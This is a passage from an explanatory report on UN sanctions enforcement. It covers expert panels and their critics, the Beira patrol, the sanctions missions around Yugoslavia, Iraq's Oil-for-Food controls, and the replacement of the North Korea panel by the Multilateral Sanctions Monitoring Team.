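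The army's offensive probably explains most of this. It began in September 1999, weeks after the panel first met and six months before it reported. The offensive deprived UNITA of airstrips, mines and a safe place to do business. It also forced the movement back to guerrilla warfare, which takes less fuel, so UNITA's fuel supply fell partly because it needed less.

The Mechanism judged that sanctions had made the remaining trade riskier for transporters and much costlier for UNITA. In 1999 the mining company De Beers stopped buying Angolan diamonds, except from one mine where it had a contract, and the panel had earlier collected what it called substantial anecdotal evidence that this had lowered UNITA's selling price. Neither body could separate these effects from those of the war. Savimbi kept fighting until government soldiers killed him in February 2002, and UNITA signed a ceasefire six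 weeks later.

### Publicity as a sanction

The panel wanted the Council to punish the governments it had named, and suggested a three-year arms embargo followed by three years of probation. The United Nations' *Security Council Votes to Tighten Sanctions Against UNITA* (2000) records that the Council instead set up the Monitoring Mechanism in resolution 1295 and promised to consider further measures. Publicity was therefore the main penalty for most of those named.

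The harm an accusation does depends on what the accused wants from others. Bulgaria hoped to join the European Union, and Möllander told RFE/RL that its link to sanctions violations was a serious obstacle. He added that Sweden would look closely at the matter when it took over the EU presidency in 2001. Bulgaria's ambassador rejected the accusations as "absolutely unfounded". According to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *UNITA rebels assisted by network of arms traffickers, diamond smugglers*, Togo and Burkina Faso also denied breaking the sanctions, but both introduced measures to stop UNITA members operating on their territory. In 2012 a panel accused Rwanda of violating the Congo arms embargo, and the United States, Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and the EU suspended aid.

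In each of these cases, another government or institution had something it could withhold. A state that needs little from its critics can ignore a report more easily. Publicity also fades, and Fowler warned that cut-rate suppliers would "re-emerge from under the rocks" once attention moved elsewhere. The Monitoring Mechanism expected UNITA to look for new friends as its old ones grew hesitant.

### From a report to a conviction

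A panel's findings can also help start a criminal investigation. In December 2000 the panel on Sierra Leone criticised Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch timber trader working in Liberia, in a report on the links between diamonds and weapons. The campaign group Global Witness later said this report was among the sources that led directly to a Dutch investigation.

In 2006 a court in The Hague convicted Kouwenhoven of breaking the arms embargo on Liberia and sentenced him to eight years in prison. An appeals court acquitted him in 2008 because it did not find the evidence reliable enough. The Dutch Supreme Court ordered a new hearing, and in April 2017, more than 16 years after the panel's report, another appeals court sentenced him to 19 years for arms trafficking and complicity in war crimes. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018, but by then he was living in South Africa, where he fought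 extradition.

### Objections and replies

Governments and individuals complain that panels accuse them without due process. In the Council's debate on the Angola report, Rwanda called the claims against it hearsay, and France said that some passages were vague and that the states concerned needed a chance to respond. Burkina Faso's representative said he had received the report only the evening before, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 4113th meeting* (2000), although journalists had already seen parts of it. Private individuals can fare worse than states, because a panel may name someone during an investigation, drop the matter for lack of evidence and never say so in a later report.

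Panels have addressed some of these problems. The Monitoring Mechanism decided in 2000 to put its allegations to the accused before publishing. In 2006 a Council working group recommended a right of reply and credible sources for every finding, and most panels now explain their methods in their reports. Many experts resist a fuller set of common rules because their cases differ so much. *UN sanctions expert panels and monitoring mechanisms* (2006), from the Human Security Research and Outreach Program, reports that four specialists consulted by Canada's foreign ministry also considered printing the evidence in detailed annexes. That would let outsiders check a claim, though it could expose informants. Even with these changes, no judge decides whether the accusation or the reply is right.

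Political interference is harder to prevent. Experts serve as individuals, may not take instructions from governments and control their own text, but these protections do not cover the choice of experts or the release of the report, where Council members have the most power. Governments can also divide a panel. Kapoor cites an account in which American officials briefed the North Korea panel on how to do its work but did not invite its Chinese and Russian members.

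Many of the panels' recommendations are not carried out. By 2010 the panels had produced more than eighty reports, and *Integrating UN Sanctions for Peace and Security* (Cortright, Lopez and colleagues, 2010) found that Council members often ignored sensible proposals even when panels repeated them. One specialist in the Canadian consultation thought some committee members preferred vague reports to hard investigation. In the Council's defence, some recommendations were too vague to act on. Reports can also have effects that do not depend on their recommendations, such as the aid cuts to Rwanda and the Dutch prosecution. The Council itself used the Sierra Leone panel's findings as the basis for its later sanctions on Liberia.

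Field investigations can be fatal. In March 2017 gunmen killed Michael Sharp and Zaida Catalán, two experts investigating violence in the Kasai region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A UN inquiry blamed militia members, a conclusion that some observers considered inadequate. The Council regularly urges states to keep experts safe, but this offers limited protection where the authorities do not control the territory or are themselves under investigation. Experts could work remotely more often, but they would then lose the chance to find witnesses independently of governments.

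### The cash shortage of 2025 and 2026

A shortage of money also limits travel. Nearly all panels draw on the UN's regular budget, but Kapoor says the team covering the Taliban, Islamic State and Al-Qaida relies on a trust fund. Even in 2006, when finances were better, a specialist in the Canadian consultation said that experts often had to lend one another travel money because the UN was so slow to repay their costs.

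In 2025 and 2026 the regular budget itself ran short because the United States and other large contributors paid late, in part or not at all. By June 2026 the UN risked running out of cash that summer, according to PassBlue's *The UN Chief’s Plan to Ease the Organization’s Cash Crunch* (2026). The General Assembly then ended a rule under which the UN had to "return" unspent money to its members even if they had never paid it in, as the United Nations' *Meetings Coverage* reports. This let the UN keep more of its cash but did not make members pay their dues.

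It is unclear how much of the shortage fell on the panels. Their mandates continued, and the Council extended the mandate of the Democratic Republic of the Congo panel until August 2027, but a mandate does not guarantee money for flights or interpreters. The panels were already weak before the crisis became acute. In *United Nations expert panels*, Clément (2025) wrote that over the previous decade they had become fewer, received less funding and met more objections, which she linked to rivalry between the major powers. A panel that cannot afford to travel will probably rely more on commercial databases and on whatever governments send it, much as the committees did before 1995.

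## Approving and inspecting shipments

Panels of experts usually learn about a shipment after it has arrived, when the target may already be using the goods. Checking goods before they leave or while they are on the way can stop a delivery, but it requires warships, customs officers or a licensing office, and it delays lawful trade. The UN tried such checks in very different ways under its sanctions on Rhodesia, the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

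### The Beira patrol

Rhodesia's refinery at Umtali received crude oil through a pipeline from Beira, a port in Mozambique. Fuel could also come by rail from Lourenço Marques, further south, or by road from South Africa. In February 1966 a Rhodesian minister announced that a tanker would soon reach Beira. On 1 March Britain posted a frigate off the port, and an aircraft carrier soon joined it. Mobley (2002), in *The Beira Patrol*, reconstructed the operation from declassified British files.

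At first the British navy could watch tankers but could stop one only with permission from the country whose flag it flew, because the Council's sanctions were still voluntary. On 4 April the frigate *Plymouth* tried to turn away the *Joanna V*, a Greek tanker whose owner had agreed to deliver 27 cargoes, about a year's supply for Rhodesia. Greece refused permission to divert the ship, and it entered Beira the next day, escorted by the frigate, as the world's press watched.

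On 9 April the Council adopted resolution 221, which Britain had drafted. It called on Britain to stop ships that it reasonably believed were carrying oil for Rhodesia from reaching Beira, "by the use of force if necessary". Britain had limited the text to one port, one product and one navy because it wanted to avoid a confrontation with South Africa and Portugal.

Aircraft based in Madagascar searched the sea lanes by radar and flew over every ship they detected. The crews carried a weekly list of tankers that London considered innocent. They reported any tanker that was not on the list, and any listed tanker that headed for Beira after declaring another port. A warship 20 to 40 miles off Beira then questioned the tanker, but only the Ministry of Defence in London could order the warship to turn it away.

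The system failed publicly in December 1967, when the French tanker *Artois* ignored warning shots from the frigate *Minerva* and sailed into port. London had meanwhile established that the tanker was not carrying Rhodesian oil, but a smuggler could have ignored the shots too. In March 1968 the ministry therefore issued a longer sequence of steps, from shots across the bow to live shells at the bridge or engine room, and Britain warned all UN members. No tanker defied the patrol after that.

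In its first five years the patrol intercepted 47 tankers bound for Beira and let 42 of them continue. The other five either refused to stop or left under escort. The small number may mean that the patrol deterred smugglers, but they could also more easily use Lourenço Marques, which resolution 221 did not cover. Between April 1966 and May 1967, 169 tankers entered that port, 58 of them under the British flag. Not all of the tankers' oil was for Rhodesia, but by September 1966 the British government estimated that 220,000 gallons a day were reaching the colony, which needed only 200,000 under rationing.

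In November 1967 the defence minister, Denis Healey, told Parliament that the patrol had been "wholly effective" in cutting off the most direct route, and cited the closure of the Umtali refinery as proof (Hansard 1967). But by Mobley's account the refinery had produced nothing since January 1966, two months before the patrol began, so the patrol can at most have kept it shut. Healey also claimed, more soundly, that Rhodesia now had to bring in refined fuel over long distances, which used up more of its foreign currency.

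The navy also worked out how many ships it would need to close the other routes. Blockading both Mozambican ports would have required about 15 frigates, and adding South Africa's ports would have required seven carriers and at least 60 frigates. Blockading Mozambique alone would have left the land route from South Africa open.

By 1968 the Ministry of Defence wanted to end the patrol, which needed six frigates to keep two on station and had little training value. The Foreign Office insisted on keeping it, because withdrawal would have suggested that Britain was giving up on sanctions. Britain could not easily share the work, because Resolution 221 authorised no other country to use force. A new resolution would have reopened the debate about South Africa and might have brought an offer of Soviet ships. The patrol became intermittent and ended on 25 June 1975, when Mozambique became independent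 and promised not to pass oil on to Rhodesia.

### Customs officers around Yugoslavia

On 30 May 1992 the Council banned nearly all trade with the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, because of its role in the war in Bosnia. It put the new measures under the committee it had created the previous December to oversee an arms embargo on all of the former Yugoslavia. Serbia's neighbours now had to police long land borders with a major trading partner, and several asked for help.

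The help came from a security organisation of European and North American states, now called the OSCE, which sent customs officers to work with national officials. The first three sanctions assistance missions opened in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania in October 1992. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, noted that others followed in Albania, Croatia, Macedonia and Ukraine. The visiting officers advised the host country's officers, who decided whether to let a lorry or train through.

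SAMCOMM, a communications centre in Brussels, linked the missions with one another and with national authorities. It also followed up suspected violations and sent evaluations to the UN committee. By March 1995 it had 26 staff, ten of them from the European Commission, according to a letter dated 24 September 1996 from the chairman of the Security Council's Yugoslavia committee (Somavia, 1996). In it, Somavia passed on the findings of a meeting in Copenhagen of governments and organisations that had run the operation.

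A hypothetical example shows why such a centre was useful. In early 1993, a lorry carrying tyres from Austria to a buyer in Macedonia reaches the Hungarian border with Serbia. Tyres may cross Serbia only with the UN committee's permission, and the driver has a letter granting it. The border officer sends copies of the papers to SAMCOMM in Brussels, which asks Austrian customs what the exporter declared, the UN Secretariat whether the letter is genuine, and the mission in Macedonia whether the buyer exists. If their answers match the papers, the lorry goes on, and the mission in Macedonia watches for it. If it never arrives, the tyres have probably stayed in Serbia. The Rhodesia committee could wait months for a government to answer such questions.

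The Council tightened the rules twice because goods "in transit" were an obvious loophole. In November 1992 it banned the transit of fuel, metals, vehicles and other sensitive goods unless the committee approved each shipment. In April 1993 it extended the approval requirement to nearly all goods, froze Yugoslav funds abroad and closed Montenegro's coastal waters to commercial shipping.

From June 1993, eight patrol boats supported the Romanian, Hungarian and Bulgarian authorities on the Danube, the main waterway through Serbia. The boats were part of a mission of the Western European Union, a defence alliance. The committee approved 95% of applications to move goods along the river, according to the United Nations' *Yugoslav Sanctions Committee Submits Final Report to Security Council and Is Dissolved* (1996). That rate could reflect careful applicants or a lenient committee. Either way,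 the applications gave inspectors a description of the cargo to compare with what was on board.

In the Adriatic, 14 countries contributed to Sharp Guard, a joint operation of NATO and the Western European Union. By its end in June 1996, their forces had challenged 74,192 ships, boarded 5,951 and sent 1,480 of those to Italian ports for a fuller search, according to the military history *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*. NATO's *Operation Sharp Guard* (1996) gives slightly lower, rounded figures and adds that six ships were caught trying to break the embargo and that reportedly none succeeded. A ship that slipped through unnoticed would not have been reported, but so many patrols can't have missed many large ships. Smuggling by land was harder to stop, and traders brought in petrol by lorry and small boat.

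Early and late verdicts on the whole operation differ sharply. GAO's *Serbia-Montenegro* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the UN committee had failed to monitor governments and investigate alleged violations, and that Serbia's neighbours lacked the help they needed. The committee's final report called state compliance with the economic sanctions "good". Both may be right, since the audit came out on 22 April 1993, four days before the strictest rules took effect and two months before the Danube boats were fully operational. The committee was also judging its own work, although it did admit that the arms embargo had gone less well.

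The Copenhagen meeting also claimed that sanctions may have been the most important reason why Belgrade accepted the Dayton peace agreement in November 1995. This is hard to show because Croatian and Bosnian offensives and NATO air strikes had changed the war that summer and autumn. A better example of sanctions affecting Belgrade's conduct came in August 1994, when it broke with the Bosnian Serbs over their rejection of a peace plan and closed the border to everything except food, clothing and medicine. It then let international monitors work beside its customs officers. Belgrade had a clear economic motive for these steps, and the Council rewarded them in September by suspending some of the sanctions.

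### Iraq and the 661 committee

The Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in Resolution 661 on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The committee that oversaw the ban, known as the 661 committee, lasted until 21 November 2003. According to the United Nations, it also supervised the Oil-for-Food Programme, under which Iraq could again export oil from December 1996. Buyers paid into a bank account controlled by the UN, and Iraq could spend its share on food, medicine and other civilian goods if the committee approved the contracts. Iraq agreed to the programme on condition that it could choose its own customers and suppliers.

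Any of the committee's 15 members could place a contract on "hold" indefinitely while asking for more information. The United States placed most of the holds, usually because it feared that Iraq would use the goods for weapons. By the spring of 2002, contracts worth more than $5 billion were on hold, including equipment for power stations, waterworks and oilfields.

In March 1996, the Council added a notification system for dual-use goods in resolution 1051. Both Iraq and the exporting country's government had to report each sale of a listed item to the UN's weapons inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two reports on each item could then be compared, much as mirror statistics compare two countries' trade records, but neither method could detect a sale that neither side reported.

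A hypothetical order illustrates the controls. In 1997 an Iraqi ministry orders a $100,000 pump for a waterworks. The pump resists corrosion, so it could also move the chemicals used to make nerve gas.

1. **Approval.** The supplier's government sends the contract to the UN in New York, and both governments notify the inspectors. A committee member places a hold and asks which alloy the pump is made of and where it will stand. Four months later it is satisfied and lifts the hold.
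2. **Delivery.** The pump travels by lorry through Jordan. At the Iraqi border, agents of a private company working for the UN compare it with the approved papers. The UN's bank pays the supplier only after they confirm that it has arrived.
3. **End-use check.** Inspectors visit the waterworks, record the serial number and attach a tag. They come back unannounced to see whether the pump is still there.

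The third step stopped in December 1998, when the inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes. They did not return until November 2002. UN relief staff tracked some sensitive goods in the meantime, but they were not weapons specialists. The border agents checked only goods that Iraq had bought through the programme, so a lorry with other cargo could drive past them.

The Council simplified the approvals in May 2002. Under resolution 1409, UN inspectors and the atomic energy agency compared each contract with a Goods Review List of several hundred pages. A contract with nothing on the list could go ahead without the committee's approval. The Council had prepared the change the previous November in resolution 1382, which SIPRI's *Sanctions applied by the European Union* describes as making "important modifications". The new procedure ran for only ten months before the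 American-led invasion, too short to judge how well it would have kept out dual-use goods.

### Kickbacks, smuggling and weapons

The approval system was designed to find dangerous goods but had weak control of prices, which Iraq exploited. From 2000, Iraq usually demanded a secret payment of about 10% from its suppliers. In the invented example, the supplier would raise the pump's price to $110,000, collect it from the UN account and pass $10,000 to the Iraqi government. The pump would still match its papers and arrive at the waterworks. UN officials warned the committee about suspicious prices in about 70 contracts, but no member is known to have blocked one for that reason.

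An independent inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, reported on the UN's oil-for-food programme in October 2005. It estimated that Iraq had received $1.55 billion in kickbacks on contracts with 2,253 companies and $229 million in illegal surcharges on oil. Iraq had made far more, about $11 billion, by smuggling oil outside the programme. Much of that oil went to Jordan, Syria and Turkey, and the committee's members knowingly tolerated some of this trade.

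The committee did find a way to stop the surcharges, but it also ended many of the oil sales that paid for food and medicine. Traders could afford the surcharges because the official oil price was often below the market price. From late 2001 the United States and Britain delayed approving prices until after the oil had been loaded, so traders could no longer count on a margin.

The controls worked better against weapons than against corruption. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian inspectors led at the end by Charles Duelfer, searched for banned weapons programmes. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear programme had steadily declined since 1991 and that Iraq had made no concerted effort to restart it. The inspectors found no militarily significant stocks of chemical weapons, but they concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted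 to restore his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and that Iraq's chemical industry had partly recovered and still had the knowledge needed to resume production.

Missiles were a partial exception. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq had illegally imported 380 rocket engines. This shows that bulky military goods could enter Iraq while no inspectors were there.

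It is hard to say how much of the nuclear decline was due to import controls. Inspectors had destroyed or removed much of the equipment by the late 1990s, and Saddam had a strong reason to avoid attention because he wanted the sanctions lifted. But the nuclear programme also stayed dormant during the four years without inspectors, even though Iraq had billions of dollars in illicit income. This suggests that the earlier destruction and the continuing sanctions helped keep the programme dormant even without inspectors present every day.

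### Costs, coverage and the neighbours

Different parties paid for the three systems. Britain paid for the Beira patrol, which used 76 ships in all and cost about £100 million by one estimate that Mobley cites. Iraq paid for its own supervision, since the UN kept about 3% of the programme's $64 billion in oil revenue, or roughly $1.9 billion, for administration and weapons inspections. Foreign governments paid for the ships and customs missions around Yugoslavia, but Yugoslavia's neighbours lost much more in trade.

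The table below shows the losses seven of them claimed, as reported in the United Nations' *Economic assistance to States affected by the implementation of the Security Council* (1994) resolutions on Yugoslavia. "External losses" are losses in trade and other current payments with foreign countries. The total also includes lost output, jobs and taxes at home.

| Country | Period | Total claimed ($m) | Share of GDP | External losses ($m) |
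|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | one year | 307 | 46.6% | 63 |
| Bulgaria | June 1992–December 1993 | 3,751 | 28.1% | 1,833 |
| Hungary | June 1992–December 1993 | 1,130 | 2.1% | 980 |
| Macedonia | one year | 1,847 | 115.4% | 464 |
| Romania | June 1992–May 1993 | 8,973 | 59.7% | 1,282 |
| Slovakia | June 1992–December 1993 | 288 | 1.9% | 181 |
| Ukraine | June 1992–May 1993 | 2,356 | 11.1% | 2,208 |
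| **Total** | | **18,652** | | **7,011** |

These claims are almost certainly too high. Romania's total is seven times its external losses, while Ukraine's is barely above its own, which suggests that the two governments counted different things. The United Nations found that governments had generally ignored exports redirected to other customers and savings on imported materials that factories no longer needed. Suppose a factory loses $10 million of Serbian orders, sells $6 million of the goods elsewhere and saves $1 million on imported materials. It has lost $3 million but might report a loss of $10 million. War and the end of communism were also damaging these economies. The United Nations still had no doubt that the losses were large, especially because traffic had to take long detours around Serbia. More than 60% of Bulgaria's exports to European markets had previously passed through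 the area under sanctions.

Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a state with "special economic problems" caused by sanctions may consult the Security Council, but it has no right to payment. The Council acknowledged such hardship as early as 1973, in the case of Zambia, which had relied on routes through Rhodesia. Eight countries, including distant Uganda, invoked the article over the sanctions on Yugoslavia. The committee examined each request and appealed to other states for aid, but by August 1994 only 19 states had replied to the Secretary-General.

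The affected countries received some aid. The International Monetary Fund lent them more than usual for their size, and the European Union budgeted 100 million ecus, its currency unit at the time, for transport projects in the region in 1994. That was about $120 million, less than 2% of the external losses claimed. A consultant for the UN's development programme suggested cheaper forms of compensation, such as reserving contracts in Bosnia's reconstruction for firms from the affected countries or giving those countries Yugoslavia's unused trade quotas. Governments did not agree on any permanent scheme.

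Compensating the target's neighbours matters for coverage because a land embargo depends on their cooperation. Yugoslavia's neighbours mostly cooperated despite their losses. They wanted closer ties with the Western governments that were sending the customs officers, and they could expect little from a country at war. Jordan depended on cheap Iraqi oil and had asked for help under Article 50. When it went on importing the oil, the 661 committee only "took note". This was a form of compensation, but it let Iraq earn money outside UN control. Rhodesia's neighbours included South Africa and Portuguese Mozambique, which opposed the sanctions from the start, so aid would probably not have changed their minds.

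### Harm to civilians and lawful trade

Naval checks did the least harm, because most ships lost little time. In the Adriatic, patrols let 92% of the ships they challenged continue without boarding them. The main danger was that a patrol would make a mistake, as when the *Minerva* fired warning shots at a tanker that turned out to have done nothing wrong. On the Danube, the committee reduced delays by issuing blanket permits for many shipments at once, as the countries along the river had suggested. Lorries faced longer delays, and the United States and the European Union paid for extra lanes, parking areas and customs buildings at congested crossings.

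The controls on Iraq did far more damage because they covered all the imports of a country that had depended on selling oil. As in Yugoslavia, food and medicine were exempt in principle, but Iraq had little lawful income to buy them with before the oil-for-food programme began. Holds later delayed repairs to power and water systems, because one missing part could leave a plant idle even if the committee had approved everything else.

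The best-known estimate of the harm sanctions did to Iraqis is now in doubt. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a survey in which deaths of children under five in central and southern Iraq had more than doubled, from 56 to 131 per 1,000 births. Surveys after 2003 showed no such rise. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the earlier data. The sanctions still did harm, since incomes had collapsed and most Iraqis depended on government rations, but nobody has a reliable count of the deaths the sanctions caused.

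In 1995, before the first oil-for-food shipments, the Council's five permanent members agreed that future sanctions should minimise harm to the most vulnerable people. Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions* (2013) says that concern about this harm helped push the Council towards narrower measures. Narrower lists of restricted goods also make inspection easier, because customs officers can examine a few suspicious machines more closely than a country's entire imports. But someone has to keep the list up to date, and a harmless-looking part that is not on it will pass unchecked.

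## What happens when a major power withdraws support

A permanent member that withdraws its support for open-ended UN sanctions can't repeal them alone, but it can stop enforcing them at home and veto the renewal of the experts who would report this. Russia used its veto to close the panel on North Korea in 2024. In Iran's case, Russia and China go further and deny that the sanctions are in force.

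### The 1718 committee and its panel

The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and created the 1718 Committee, named after the resolution. In 2009 it added a panel of experts to report on violations twice a year and recommend ways to stop them. The experts came from countries with opposed interests, including the United States, South Korea, China and Russia, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The new face of North Korean sanctions monitoring*.

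*Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime*, a 38 North essay, describes how the panel declined. The panel's coordinator from 2021 to 2023 wrote it within weeks of Russia's veto of the panel's renewal. The panel could publish only what all its experts accepted. Russian and Chinese experts used this rule to keep whole investigations out of the reports and to remove or weaken analysis their governments disliked. The UN Secretariat, which hired the experts on condition that they be impartial, did nothing to stop them. Each report then went to the committee, where Russia and China had a second veto. By the coordinator's account, the committee approved humanitarian exemptions efficiently but since 2017 had not acted on any of the panel's recommendations for enforcing the sanctions.

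These vetoes also reduced the evidence the panel received. Suppose a government gives the panel satellite photographs of a North Korean ship passing coal to another vessel at sea. The panel confirms the transfer from shipping records, but one expert objects and the panel drops the case from its report. The government has revealed what its satellites can see and gained nothing, so it withholds its next photographs. The coordinator says that governments became less willing to share intelligence for this reason.

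He was arguing for a new body outside the UN, so he had a reason to stress the panel's faults, but he also defended its work. Most governments had no other detailed guide to what the sanctions required, and many used the reports to improve their customs controls. Banks and insurers acted on the names of companies, ships and account holders far more readily than the committee did. Those decisions were mostly private, so nobody can say how much trade they stopped.

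### The veto of March 2024

Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, while China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions had no expiry date and remained binding, but the committee continued without investigators.

Russia argued that the panel was biased and relied on Western information. The coordinator concedes that much of the information was Western, but says the panel checked it independently and repeatedly asked Russia and China for information, which neither provided.

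Russia also had a more direct interest in closing the panel. The National reports that Britain accuses Russia of using North Korean ballistic missiles in Ukraine, and buying them would violate the sanctions that the panel monitored. Russia already had an expert who could block findings, so its decision to close the panel suggests that blocking had not kept out everything it wanted to hide.

### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

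In October 2024, 11 states formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work outside the UN. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Their steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025.

The team published two reports in 2025. The first, in May, mainly covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including arms transfers and Russian training of North Korean troops, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*. The second, in October, covered cyber activity and the North Korean IT workers who use stolen or purchased identities to get well-paid jobs with foreign companies.

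The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published its third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, on 16 September 2026. The report draws on information from the 11 governments and public sources, and the team says it could not independently verify everything it took from the media.

Before publishing, the team notified 35 countries, nearly all of those it planned to name, so that they could respond. It printed a reply only if it contained new, substantive information or described action the government had taken, so readers can't tell how many governments simply denied the claims. The team also offered to publicise the efforts of governments that investigate or send workers home. The Rhodesia committee had instead pressured governments by publishing the names of those that failed to answer.

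### Counting the workers

In 2017 the Council barred North Koreans from earning income in other countries and told governments to send those already there home by the end of 2019. The MSMT estimates that tens of thousands are still abroad. The figures below for "all other countries" are the MSMT's totals minus its figures for China and Russia.

| Host | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
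| China | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Russia | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| All other countries | 600 | 1,280 |
| **Total** | **35,600** | **101,280** |

The totals look more precise than they are. The high estimate is almost three times the low one, and its last four digits come entirely from countries that host about 1% of the workers. Newspapers often reported only the top of the range. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026), for example, gave the figure as around 100,000.

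The team estimates that the workers earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The low estimates of workers and revenue imply about $12,600 per worker. But the team puts the average annual wage in Russia at $7,500, and says monthly wages there can be up to five times those in China. The low estimates are therefore consistent only if a small number of workers earn much more than the rest. IT workers might, since some make up to $10,000 a month. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) says that much of the revenue came from them.

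Other estimates suggest a higher count. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea’s Forced Labor Reaching EU Supply Chains* (2026) gives a figure of more than 100,000 workers in 40 countries. It also cites a 2024 estimate that non-IT workers alone earn the government about $500 million a year. At the Russian wage, earning that much would take about 67,000 people.

Human Rights Watch also describes interviews by Global Rights Compliance with 21 workers in Russia. They earned around $800 a month, of which the state typically took about $600, and after other deductions some kept as little as $10. Those wages are close to the MSMT's average, but the two sources are not fully independent, because Global Rights Compliance also gave workers' testimonies to the MSMT.

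### What followed the reports

The September report has an annex, "Actions Resulting from MSMT Reporting". According to Greig, the report credits Argentina, Laos, Pakistan and Vietnam with meaningful steps after the October 2025 report on IT workers. The MSMT had an interest in showing results and chose which actions to count, so each case needs a closer look.

The best evidence comes from Argentina and Pakistan, which do not belong to the MSMT but acted against people connected with the scheme that the report described. Argentina began investigating a woman suspected of laundering IT workers' earnings, and froze some assets. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger who had supplied IT workers with identity documents, and investigated two other people. Greig mentions no convictions.

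The evidence from Laos and Vietnam is weaker. Laos set up a national committee on the IT workers and confirmed that 19 of the North Koreans named in the report had entered the country in 2018 and 2019. But it said all of them had left by 2025, which means many may have gone before the report came out in October. It also said several of the companies in the report did not exist. The United States imposed sanctions on companies and individuals in both countries in March 2026, but as an MSMT member it may already have had the information and might have acted without any report.

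China took some of the toughest measures against North Korean IT workers, but for its own reasons. In April 2025 its police reportedly arrested one for stealing military secrets, and by July new IT workers were having trouble entering the country. Both happened months before the MSMT's report on IT workers. The restrictions did not end the business. One company leased a building in Sinuiju, on the North Korean side of the border, where its staff could use the Chinese internet without entering China.

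The reports have had no visible effect on the total number of workers. China sent home between 10,000 and 20,000 from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, and the MSMT expects more. Russia disguises workers by giving them student visas, according to the team, and employs some in military drone factories. Investigations in Argentina and Pakistan can make it harder to move money or forge papers, but at least 98% of the workers are in China and Russia.

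### The panel and the MSMT compared

The table shows the main differences between the two bodies. The entries on how the panel worked in practice rely largely on its former coordinator.

| | UN panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Could question any government in the UN's name, but states withheld some intelligence | Has intelligence from 11 governments, but no UN authority to request more |
| Speed | Two reports a year, if all the experts agreed | Three reports in its first two years |
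| Secrecy | Experts from rival powers saw sensitive material | Members need not share material with Russia or China |
| Independence | Experts were supposed to act as individuals | Governments run the team and supply its information |
| Legitimacy | Mandate from the Security Council | No UN mandate |

The panel's advantage in access was smaller than it appeared. During the coordinator's two years in the post, neither the suspected violators nor the states helping them gave a constructive answer to the panel's questions. The MSMT has already received some useful replies, including one from Laos, although Laos had less at stake than Russia or China.

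The MSMT has not reported faster than the panel did, although it doesn't need Russian or Chinese consent. The panel's schedule would have produced about four reports between October 2024 and September 2026, while the MSMT's third report came 11 months after its second. The coordinator had recommended more frequent reports, with short ones on individual incidents as they happened.

Sharing intelligence within a smaller group makes it easier to use, but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. For example, Greig cites a claim in the September report that a North Korean IT company tried to get Chinese residency permits by passing its workers off as a trading company's staff. The source is an unnamed MSMT member, so a reader can't judge whether that government had a reason to exaggerate.

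The MSMT's greatest weakness is its lack of independence. The coordinator had wanted professional investigators of any nationality, who would stay out of cases involving their own countries and preferably work within an international organisation. The 11 governments kept control instead, and they may be less keen to investigate trade that leads back to their own companies. Human Rights Watch describes a 2024 investigation by the Outlaw Ocean Project, a journalism organisation, that traced seafood from Chinese plants using North Korean labour to buyers in the United States, Canada and Europe, including an importer that supplied cafeterias in the European Parliament.

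The team's legitimacy was in question from the start, as the Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) pointed out a month after the first steering committee meeting. The public doesn't always distinguish the team from the UN, and even Greig's article calls the team's reports UN reports. This mistake makes the team seem to have the UN's authority, which its critics can attack as false.

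### The objections and the members' reply

North Korea calls the September report illegal and fabricated. Its foreign ministry argues that the country's treaties with other countries give it the right to exchanges with them, and that no third party may investigate those exchanges. It also rejects the UN sanctions as violations of the country's sovereignty. Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea dismissed the team as an American-backed "ghost group".

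The treaty argument is weak because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives duties under the Charter priority over other agreements. A treaty with North Korea therefore does not entitle Russia or China to employ its workers. The complaint about the MSMT's status is stronger, since the Security Council did not appoint the team. But governments can publish what they know about violations without a UN mandate, and the MSMT does not claim to demand answers in the UN's name, which would require one.

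Russia objects more to the sanctions themselves than to who monitors them. In August 2026 its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that sanctions on North Korea and several African countries had become a "favourite instrument of foreign policy pressure" and that the original reasons for them were no longer relevant (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). In the former coordinator's view, China has been no more willing than Russia to enforce the sanctions on North Korea. But both countries voted for those sanctions, and the Council has not repealed them.

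The MSMT's members reply that Russia created the gap they are filling. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, issued with the September report, they ask the Council to restore the panel with "the same strength and structure". That would bring back the panel's UN mandate, but probably also the consensus rule that Russian and Chinese experts had used to block findings.

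### Iran and the return of sanctions

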